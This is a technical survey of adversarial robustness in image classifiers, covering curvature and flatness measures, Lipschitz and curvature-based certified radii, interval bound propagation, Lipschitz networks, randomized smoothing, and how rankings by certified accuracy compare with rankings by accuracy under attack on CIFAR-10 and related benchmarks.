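At all eight radii tested, the penalised network had both the smaller bound and the lower error rate, but the sizes of these differences do not match. At a radius of 1/256, the bounds differ by a factor of 2.4 while the error rates are nearly equal, since such a small perturbation rarely changes a prediction in either network. At 1/2, the error rates differ by a factor of 2.3 and the bounds by only 1.3. Because the experiment compares just two networks, one of which was trained to be less steep, it shows that a local bound can order a pair correctly but not how often this happens.

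In the same experiment, the mean guaranteed radius for the 20 inputs in the penalised network is 0.0122 when the best local bound is used for each input, about six times the 0.0020 that the product of layer norms gives. The radii vary widely between inputs, mostly because their margins differ. At a ball radius of 1/2, the local bound is 59.96 for all 20 inputs, yet the guaranteed radius ranges from 0.00017 to 0.017, a factor of about 100. PGD with a radius of 1/2 left more than 95% of test images correctly classified, so either most minimal adversarial perturbations are at least 40 times as large as the mean guaranteed radius, or PGD missed many smaller ones.

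## Mathematical results on the curvature and flatness of the loss

The first-order estimate treats the gradient of the loss as constant around an image. Input curvature measures how fast that gradient changes as the image changes. If the loss curves upwards, an attacker can raise it by more than the first-order estimate. For a given gradient, a network with lower curvature therefore tends to be more robust.

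Flatness usually refers to how little the loss changes when the network's weights change and the images stay the same. Researchers also use "flat" and "sharp" to describe how the loss responds to changes in the input, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that the two are related in a linear model. There, changing the input has the same effect on the output as a suitable change to the weights, so a loss that is flat in the weights also changes little when the input does. In a deep network, a perturbation passes through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the last weights, so any such link needs a proof.

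### Computing input curvature

The input Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue, ν, is the greatest upward curvature in any direction.

Finding ν does not require the whole matrix. The product of H and a vector z is the rate at which the gradient changes in direction z, which one can estimate from two gradients a small step h apart:

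Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz, y) − ∇L(x, y)) / h

*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) computes the largest eigenvalue, ν, by power iteration, the method that Tsuzuku and colleagues use for spectral norms, and stops at a relative error of about 0.0001. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which is not ν if the loss curves downwards more strongly than upwards.

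Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, use a cheaper measure that looks in one direction only. They take the sign of each entry of the gradient, rescale the result to length 1, and call it z. Their measure is then

‖∇L(x + hz, y) − ∇L(x, y)‖₂ / h

which takes two backward passes. They chose this direction because earlier work had found high curvature along the gradient, and because an ℓ∞ attacker moves along the gradient's signs. The measure can miss curvature elsewhere. As a check, they also averaged the squared length of Hz over 100 random vectors, which estimates the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

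The step h should not be too small. A ReLU network's scores are linear within each activation pattern, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. With a tiny h, both gradients usually come from the same pattern, so the estimate leaves out the jumps in slope between patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore keep h large enough to capture changes across the neighbourhood an attacker can reach.

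They computed the eigenvalues at 100 test images for a ResNet-18 before and after adversarial fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, curvature fell sharply, and weak attacks became nearly as effective as strong ones. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method but only 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After fine-tuning, it had 61.0% and 56.9%. When the gradient hardly changes within the budget, a single step along it comes close to the worst case.

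### Bounds on the minimal adversarial perturbation

Fine-tuning changes more than curvature, so this comparison cannot isolate its effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore studied a loss that is exactly quadratic near the image:

L(x + δ, y) = L(x, y) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the input gradient. Let c be the increase in loss that causes a misclassification, which for two classes and cross-entropy is log 2 − L(x, y). Let u be the eigenvector of length 1 that belongs to ν, and suppose that ν is positive. The length r of the smallest perturbation that raises the loss by c then satisfies

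(√(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖) / ν ≤ r ≤ (√((g · u)² + 2νc) − |g · u|) / ν

The lower bound assumes that the attacker gets the full benefit of both gradient and curvature. A perturbation of length r can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr², and setting this equal to c and solving for r gives the left-hand side. The upper bound assumes that the attacker moves along u, in the direction that makes the gradient term non-negative, which raises the loss by |g · u|r + ½νr². If the gradient is parallel to u, the two bounds are equal and give the exact distance.

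Both bounds shrink as either the curvature or the gradient grows. The table shows the distance when the gradient points along u and misclassification requires a loss increase of 1.

| Gradient norm | Curvature ν | Distance to misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.37 |

For either gradient, adding curvature brings the adversarial example closer. But the loss with gradient 0.1 and curvature 4 is safer than the loss with gradient 2 and no curvature, so ranking the two by curvature would give the wrong order.

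The result is also only as accurate as the quadratic approximation. For example, a classifier with one input x might assign the positive class when its score, kx, is above zero. For an image of that class, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−kx)). At x = 1, the true distance to the decision boundary is 1 for every positive k. The formula gives the following estimates.

| k | Gradient norm | Curvature | Estimated distance | True distance |
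|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 17.4 | 1 |

The approximation works well for the two smaller values of k. For k = 10, as in the tanh example, the loss is almost flat at the image and rises only near the boundary. Curvature is low for k = 0.1 and k = 10 and much higher in between, although all three classifiers make identical decisions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that a small gradient may reflect gradient masking rather than robustness.

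### When adversarial loss follows the largest eigenvalue

Zhao and colleagues studied curvature along a path of networks. They trained two networks with the same architecture and joined their weights by a curve, then adjusted the curve so that every network on it had a low ordinary loss. They attacked nine networks along each curve with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The ordinary loss showed no barrier along the curves, but the adversarial loss peaked between the two ends, even when both end networks had been adversarially trained. The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian rose and fell with the adversarial loss.

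They also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the quadratic approximation holds and the attacker takes a step of length ε along the gradient. The increase in loss is then

ε‖g‖ + ½ε² ĝᵀHĝ

where ĝ is the gradient rescaled to length 1. If all networks on the path have the same ordinary loss and the same gradient norm at an image, only the last term can differ between them. If the gradient also points along the top eigenvector, that term equals ½ε²ν, so the adversarial loss rises in step with ν.

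The gradient is much closer to the direction of the top eigenvector in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images as the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. It averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, while two random directions would give about 0.02. The top eigenvector contributes ν times the square of the alignment to the curvature along the gradient, which is about 18% of ν at an alignment of 0.43 and about 81% at 0.90.

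The assumption about gradient norms is harder to defend, because two networks can have the same loss at an image and different gradients there. Zhao and colleagues derive equal norms from the constant ordinary loss by differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to the input. This step is justified if the losses are equal throughout a neighbourhood of the image, but then the Hessians would also match, and the networks would not differ in curvature there. The proposition is best read as a conditional statement about networks with similar gradients.

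Even on these paths, the eigenvalue tracked adversarial loss better than it tracked the error rate on adversarial images. Zhao and colleagues note that its correlation with that error rate was not necessarily high. Once an image is misclassified, its loss can keep growing without affecting robust accuracy.

### Provable curvature bounds

Like a Jacobian norm, the curvature at one image guarantees nothing about nearby images, so a proof of robustness needs an upper bound on the curvature at every input the attacker can reach. The correct class's lead in score over another class is also easier to work with than the loss, because the lead is zero exactly at the boundary between the two classes.

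Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived limits on the curvature of the lead, meaning one class's score minus another's, for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. In a network with one hidden layer, the Hessian of the lead is W₁ᵀDW₁, where W₁ is the first weight matrix and D is diagonal. Each entry of D is the second derivative of one neuron's activation times the difference between that neuron's weights for the two classes. The second derivative of tanh lies between about −0.77 and 0.77, so each entry has a largest and a smallest possible value. Replacing every entry by its largest value gives a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is an upper limit on the curvature for all inputs. Using the smallest values gives a lower limit in the same way. Singla and Feizi also extend the calculation to deeper networks.

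They then look for the nearest point on the decision boundary by minimising half the squared distance from the image plus a multiple η of the lead. The first term has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so the sum stays convex if η is small enough compared with the curvature limits, and a standard optimiser can find its lowest point. Every such η gives a lower bound on the distance, and the method picks the η that gives the largest bound. If the lowest point lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example for that pair of classes. This happened for 44.17% of MNIST cases with a two-layer network, 22.59% with three layers and 19.53% with four. The guarantee is worthless when the curvature limits are loose, and Singla and Feizi report that these limits can be very large for deep networks trained without a curvature penalty.

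Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the numerical search with a formula. Let m be the lead, G the norm of its gradient at the image, and B an upper bound on its curvature. The class cannot change within the radius

(√(G² + 2Bm) − G) / B

The radius that covers all classes is the smallest of the radii for the wrong classes. The formula has the same form as the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but B holds everywhere, so the radius is proven. Like the radius from a Lipschitz bound, it does not change when all scores are rescaled.

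A curvature bound can give a larger radius than a Lipschitz bound when the network is much less steep at the image than elsewhere. With a lead of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 10 for that lead, the Lipschitz radius is 0.3. If the gradient norm at the image is 2 and the curvature bound is 20, the curvature-based radius is 0.46. The Lipschitz radius becomes the larger of the two once the curvature bound exceeds about 53.

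The same quantities can also be used to prove that an adversarial example exists within a certain distance, which a Lipschitz constant alone cannot do. If the gradient is steep and the curvature bound is low, the lead cannot level off before it reaches zero. With a lead m of 3, a gradient norm G of 8 and a curvature bound B of 5, the distance to the boundary is between 0.34 and 0.43. When 2Bm is larger than G², these quantities give no upper limit on the distance.

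Entesari and colleagues compute B one layer at a time. In the ℓ2 norm, if one block has curvature bound B₁ and Lipschitz constant L₁ and the next has B₂ and L₂, the pair has a curvature bound of B₁L₂ + B₂L₁². This rule scales to deeper networks, but overestimating the Lipschitz constants makes the curvature bound looser, especially where they are squared. To reduce this effect, they also use "anchored" constants, which are computed by comparing the image with every other point instead of comparing all pairs of points. For tanh at an input of 2, the anchored constant is below 0.582, while the global one is 1.

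### Measuring flatness in the weights

The simplest measure of flatness is the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) shows why this measure is unreliable. The paper's adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a largest eigenvalue of 1,990. Doubling the weights of its convolutional layers reduced the eigenvalue to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936. Neither change affected robustness, because the batch normalisation after each layer cancels the rescaling. When the weights double, a change of a given size has half the effect, so the second derivatives fall by a factor of about four.

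They therefore limit the change to each layer to a fraction of the length of its weight vector. Their average-case measure is the mean adversarial loss over ten random weight changes of up to 50% of that length, minus the adversarial loss with the original weights. They run 20 steps of PGD against the network after each change. For the worst-case measure, they search for the most harmful combination of weight change and input perturbation, with the weight change limited to 0.075% of each layer's length. Lower values of both measures mean a flatter loss.

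These measures support the case for flatness. Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which the adversarial loss keeps falling on training images but starts to rise on test images. In the ResNet-18, this began shortly after epoch 60 of 150, and flatness worsened at the same time. Across all the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. The correlation was only 0.27 when they measured average-case flatness on the ordinary loss instead of the adversarial loss.

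The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. AT-AWP is a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the weights adversarially, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that seeks flat regions. SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU. Early stopping means using the network saved at the epoch with the best robustness on held-out images.

| Change to adversarial training | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust accuracy, full training | Robust accuracy, early stopping |
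|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 6.48 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 4.20 | 40.0% | 46.3% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Weight clipping | 0.41 | 4.57 | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| AT-AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

The flatness figures are for the fully trained networks. Entropy-SGD had the lowest average-case value but only middling robust accuracy, and SiLU improved robust accuracy despite worsening the average-case value. Early stopping brought plain adversarial training to 45.4% robust accuracy, above both Entropy-SGD and weight clipping, so these two methods seem to help mainly by preventing overfitting. This fits the finding by Stutz and colleagues that early stopping itself leads to flatter minima.

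The evidence links flatness to how well robustness carries over from training to test images. All the networks were adversarially trained, so the experiments do not show that a flat minimum makes an ordinarily trained network robust. The flatness measure also saves no computation over a direct metric, since it requires an attack after every weight change, and any weakness in that attack affects the flatness value too.

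### From flat weights to stable inputs

Walter and colleagues tried to prove a link between flatness and robustness, using a measure from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2021) that was designed to solve the rescaling problem. They apply a simplified version to the last weight matrix w, which turns a vector of features φ(x) into class scores. This version, relative sharpness, multiplies the squared norm of w by the sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian for w. For cross-entropy they derive an explicit formula:

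κ = ‖w‖² · Σ p(x, k)(1 − p(x, k)) · ‖φ(x)‖²

The sum over all classes k is large when the network is unsure and close to zero when the network is confident. With two classes, it is 0.5 at even odds, 0.02 when one class has a probability of 99%, and 0.0002 at 99.99%. The other factors are the sizes of the weights and the features. The correct label y does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake can have the same sharpness as a confident correct answer.

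The proof that κ limits the effect of an attack has three steps:

1. If Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute the features, an input perturbation of length ε changes the feature vector by at most Λε.
2. Because the last layer is linear, this change in the features has the same effect as a change in w. If every feature vector has length at least q, the relative size of the change in w is at most Λε/q.
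3. A Taylor expansion of the loss in w then limits the increase. At a minimum the first-order term disappears, κ controls the second-order term, and a general limit on third derivatives covers the rest.

For K classes, M features and inputs of length at most 1, the result is

L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) ≤ Λ²κε² / (2q²) + KMΛ⁶ε³ / (24q³)

Lower sharpness shrinks only the first term of the bound. Suppose a network has 10 classes, 512 features, Λ = 10 and q = 1. Even if κ were zero, the bound would guarantee a loss increase below 0.69 only for perturbations shorter than about 0.0015. The bound also assumes that the weights minimise the loss for the image in question, whereas training minimises the average loss over many images and does not use the test images. Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a practical guarantee.

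The analysis focuses on the last layer because ReLU and linear layers add no curvature. In networks built from these layers, all curvature comes from the loss and passes backwards through the weight matrices, so if the last layer's Hessian vanishes, those of the earlier layers vanish too. Transformers are an exception because attention can introduce curvature.

### Rescaling the last layer

The formula for κ suggests that multiplying w by a number a greater than 1 can flatten a network without retraining it. If we ignore bias terms, as the analysis does, all scores grow by the same factor, so every decision stays the same but the probabilities become more extreme. For large a, the uncertainty term shrinks exponentially while ‖w‖² grows only with the square of a, so κ approaches zero. The same happens to any measure that multiplies a power of the weight norm by a positive power of the Hessian's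 size.

Walter and colleagues tested values of a from 0.25 to 50 on four architectures, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran a weak ℓ2 PGD attack (25 steps, total budget 0.025) on each rescaled network and recorded the loss along the attack's path. The original CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 kept 90.33% accuracy under this attack. As the bound suggests, the loss increased less in flatter networks, and the increase was close to zero for the largest values of a. In one example, the loss rose steadily from the first step with a = 0.5, while with a = 50 it stayed almost constant for most of the path and then rose sharply. The stable region varied in width between images and was generally wider where sharpness was lower, though this relationship was weaker on CIFAR-100.

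The experiment supports a claim about loss only, since the true robust accuracy is the same at a = 0.25 and a = 50.

An attack can still make rescaling appear to improve robustness. When Walter and colleagues raised a from 1 to 100 and attacked the ResNet-18 with ten steps of ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, measured robust accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, which matches its accuracy on unaltered images. Yet the adversarial examples found at a = 1 fooled the rescaled networks 100% of the time. They identify this as gradient masking. The cause is probably numerical. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient would not stop it, but at such extreme probabilities a computer may round the gradient to exactly zero.

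The relative measures of Stutz and colleagues also have this problem. They are unaffected by rescalings that leave the scores unchanged, but multiplying the last layer by a changes the scores. For large a, the loss on a misclassified image grows roughly in proportion to a, and so would the loss differences in these measures. The rescaled network would usually look sharper by these measures and flatter by relative sharpness, even though its decisions are the same.

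### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues also measured relative sharpness at each step of an ℓ∞ PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Sharpness rose at first, peaked around the decision boundary, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept increasing. The formula for κ explains this pattern. Its uncertainty term is large at the boundary, where the network assigns similar probabilities to two classes, and vanishes as the attack continues and the network becomes confident in the wrong class. The team calls this flat region beyond the boundary the "uncanny valley".

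*The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the pattern in all four architectures. On CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked around the third of ten attack steps. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack still ended in a flat one. Adversarial training with larger budgets moved the peak to later steps, and with budgets above 5/255 the attacked images stayed in sharp regions. Stronger attacks could still reach flat regions in some adversarially trained networks.

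Sharpness at a single image can therefore be low either because the image is far from the boundary or because an attack has moved it well past the boundary. In a preliminary test on a WideResNet, a threshold on relative sharpness separated unaltered CIFAR-10 images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew about the threshold could presumably stop closer to the boundary, a case the test did not cover.

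Comparing an ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one also fails to support ranking networks' robustness by flatness. Walter and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network's stable regions were about 20 times as wide, but its Hessian trace, the curvature part of relative sharpness, was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. Selecting for a lower trace would therefore have favored the less robust network. They attribute the higher trace to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

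## Certified bounds and attacks compared on the same network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a network robust at a given image by computing a lower bound on the margin over every perturbation within the budget. If the bound is positive, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction, and the image counts towards certified accuracy. Attacking the same network then shows how much robustness the proofs may have missed.

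### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest general method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, it works like this:

1. Give each input value the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and biases b, write the incoming intervals as midpoints c and half-widths r. The outgoing intervals have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
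3. At a ReLU, apply the function to both ends of each interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last linear layer. Fold the subtraction of each wrong class's score into that layer, and take the lower ends of the resulting intervals.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) report in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that this takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network.

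IBP can fail to certify a robust image. Suppose a network has one input x and its margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The image is at x = 0 and the budget is 1, so x and −x both lie in [−1, 1]. Each ReLU turns that interval into [0, 1], so the lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and IBP cannot certify the image. But ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so the true margin is 1.5 − |x|, which is at least 0.5 within the budget, and the image is robust. The IBP bound is too low because it subtracts the maximum of both ReLUs, and they could only reach those maximums together if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

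For a budget ε, the IBP lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2ε, and the true minimum is 1.5 − ε. IBP can therefore certify the image only for budgets below 0.75, although the decision boundary is 1.5 away. The product of layer norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant of |x| for the same reason, and it also gives a lower bound of −0.5 at a budget of 1.

The error compounds from layer to layer, growing exponentially with depth according to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods for certifiable networks. De Palma and colleagues found that, before training, the loss computed from IBP bounds was more than 10¹⁰ times as large for an 18-layer residual network as for convolutional networks with five or seven layers.

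### Linear relaxations and complete verification

Linear relaxations are tighter because they keep track of how values depend on the input. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

A second line bounds the output from below. Verifiers such as CROWN pass these linear bounds backwards through the network until they depend only on the input, which lets terms cancel. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when the two bounds are added, leaving 1, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the exact answer. In larger networks, the certified bound is usually somewhat below the true minimum margin.

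A complete verifier removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. It picks a ReLU that could be active or inactive within the budget and handles each case separately. In the example, ReLU(−x) is zero when x ≥ 0, so even plain intervals give a margin of at least 0.5. The case x ≤ 0 is the same by symmetry. If a case remains unproved, the verifier splits it again. Given enough time, it either proves the image robust or finds an adversarial example.

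Verification time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs, so researchers set a time limit and count unresolved images as uncertified. Mao and colleagues allow 1,000 seconds per image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a limit of 600 seconds.

### Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Another approach is to design the network so that a simple bound is tight. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the whole network does too, and the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is m(x)/√2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing this certificate takes a single forward pass.

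Simply shrinking the weights would also satisfy the constraint, but it would shrink the margins. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing*, build them with the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and V is a matrix of trainable numbers with independent columns. W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, so the length stays the same. In place of ReLU, their network uses an activation that sorts pairs of values, which loses less of the signal.

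*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates orthogonal matrices directly during training and scales the approach to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million parameters, trained with extra synthetic images, reached 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The largest ImageNet network had 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. Both budgets are smaller than RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (127.5/255) for CIFAR-10.

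Randomized smoothing works with almost any network, but it certifies a smoothed version of the network instead of the original. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if this class has a probability of at least p > 1/2 under noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this distance is about 1.16.

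Because p must be estimated from samples, a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues report that the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1%, and that certifying an image takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes, so most tests have used 1,000 images or fewer. An attack meant to test such a certificate has to target the smoothed classifier, since an attack on the original network provides little evidence about it.

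### The bracket around true robust accuracy

For the same classifier, test images, norm and budget, the following always holds if the certificates are valid:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The uncertainty lies in images that resisted the attack but have no certificate.

The table shows this bracket for two kinds of network. De Palma trained seven-layer convolutional "student" networks to be certifiable and to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher". The student figures are averages over six training runs. BRONet-M is a Lipschitz network by Lai and colleagues. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. All attacks use AutoAttack.

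| Network and dataset | Norm and budget | Unaltered images | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% | 70.62% |
| Student, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 55.18% | 35.05% | 36.40% |
| Student, TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 43.86% | 27.61% | 32.30% |
| Student, ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% | 18.35% |
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.1% | 69.9% | 76.1% |
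| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | 81.1% | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 81.1% | 40.4% | 62.6% |
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 54.3% | 19.4% | 35.5% |

On CIFAR-10, BRONet-M's gap grows from 6.2 points at the smallest budget to 22.2 at the largest. Its certificate assumes that the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way to the edge of the budget, so any overestimate of that rate widens the gap more as the budget grows. Missed adversarial examples could also explain part of the gap, and these figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

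Certified accuracy can appear to exceed accuracy under attack when the two are measured on different test images. When De Palma compared individual students with their teachers, the certified figures covered only the first 500 test images, while AutoAttack ran on the full test set. The TinyImageNet student had 32.6% certified accuracy and 32.30% accuracy under attack, which would be impossible on the same images. The ImageNet student's certified accuracy was 5.6% on the first 500 images, compared with an average of 14.12% on the full test set.

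### Rankings by certified and attacked accuracy

*CTBENCH* makes it possible to compare rankings fairly, because Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer architecture with eight methods and tuned each one. Two of these are forms of adversarial training: PGD and EDAC, a more recent variant. The other six are forms of certified training, which tries to make networks easier to verify:

- IBP minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, computed from intervals.
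- CROWN-IBP tightens that bound with linear relaxations.
- SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the full budget.
- TAPS uses IBP for the early layers and PGD for the later ones.
- STAPS combines SABR and TAPS.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss.

These are the CIFAR-10 results for ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. "Clean" means accuracy on unaltered images.

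| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0 | 72.41% | 78.71% | about 0 | 35.93% |
| EDAC | 89.18% | about 0 | 72.42% | 78.95% | about 0 | 42.48% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 48.25% | 32.59% | 32.77% |
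| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 35.69% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% | 66.09% | 51.49% | 35.11% | 35.54% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

At 2/255, the six networks with certified training have the same order by certified accuracy as by attacked accuracy. At 8/255, SABR ranks below MTL-IBP on certified accuracy but above it on attacked accuracy, and IBP drops from third to fifth. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.6 here. The disagreement may be noise, since the top five networks are within 0.3 points of each other on certified accuracy. The two orders also match on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and on MNIST at 0.1. On MNIST at 0.3, tau is only about 0.3, but all six networks are within 0.4 points of each other on both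 measures.

Adding the two adversarially trained networks removes almost all of the agreement. Across all eight networks, tau falls to 0.11 at 2/255 and 0.04 at 8/255. EDAC has the highest accuracy under attack at both budgets but almost no certified accuracy.

The "about 0" entries are based on little evidence, because Mao and colleagues tried to certify only ten images for each of these networks. De Palma tried 500 and found similar results on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the adversarially trained teacher had 73.26% accuracy under attack and 1.2% certified accuracy, while the student had 70.71% and 64.4%. At 8/255, De Palma could not certify any images for the teacher. On TinyImageNet, however, De Palma's teacher had 17.4% certified accuracy. The PGD-trained network in *CTBENCH* has similar clean and attacked accuracy on that dataset, but its certified accuracy is also listed as about 0. If the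 true share were 17.4%, a sample of ten images would include no certifiable images about 15% of the time.

The choice of norm can reverse a ranking too. When Lai and colleagues attacked a larger BRONet with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 65.8% for a network trained with SABR. The SABR network's certified accuracy at that budget was 62.6%. BRONet's certificates are for ℓ2, and covering every ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of about 111/255. Its certified accuracy was only 42.5% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255, BRONet's accuracy was 21.0%, compared with 35.7% for a SABR network trained for that budget.

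### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to certify

A verifier must bound the values inside a network for all inputs within the perturbation budget at once, and adversarial training does not directly limit those values. Two networks can withstand the same attacks even though the verifier's bounds on the values inside one are far wider.

Neurons that can switch between active and inactive within the budget cause much of the difficulty in certification, because they create the cases that branch and bound has to check. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of these neurons by adding random noise to each image 50 times and counting those that switched. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many switching neurons as the EDAC-trained one. Adversarial training also reduced the number compared with ordinary training, but not enough to make the networks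 certifiable.

De Palma and colleagues found that networks trained against attacks with more steps had a lower IBP loss, which they attribute to the networks being closer to linear around each image. But IBP still could not certify any images for their networks trained with ten-step PGD.

Certified training minimizes the upper bound instead, which restricts the network more. In *CTBENCH*, clean accuracy at 8/255 was 48.51% with IBP training and 78.71% with PGD training. Relaxations tighter than intervals often give worse results when used in training, although they might be expected to restrict the network less. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss surfaces of tighter relaxations, which are less smooth and can have jumps.

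Tight intervals are not a reliable sign of certifiability. Mao and colleagues replaced each network with a local linear approximation, then compared the width of its exact output range with the width that IBP computed. At the smaller budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks with tighter IBP bounds consistently had lower certified accuracy. The best networks had loose intervals and needed branch and bound to prove their robustness. At the larger budgets there was no such clear pattern.

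### What certified training does to accuracy under attack

De Palma and colleagues found that the effect of certified training on accuracy under attack depends on the perturbation budget and the dataset, although most researchers expect it to reduce that accuracy. They trained the seven-layer network for 160 epochs and averaged the results over five runs. Each table cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, followed by the accuracy that IBP alone could certify. N-FGSM trains against a one-step attack with added noise. ForwAbs is N-FGSM plus a penalty based on an upper bound on the widths of the network's output intervals.

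| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 40.14% / 0 | 21.13% / 0 | 15.14% / 0 | 6.15% / 0 |
| IBP | 29.43% / 29.02% | 21.72% / 21.62% | 16.73% / 16.56% | 3.78% / 3.67% |
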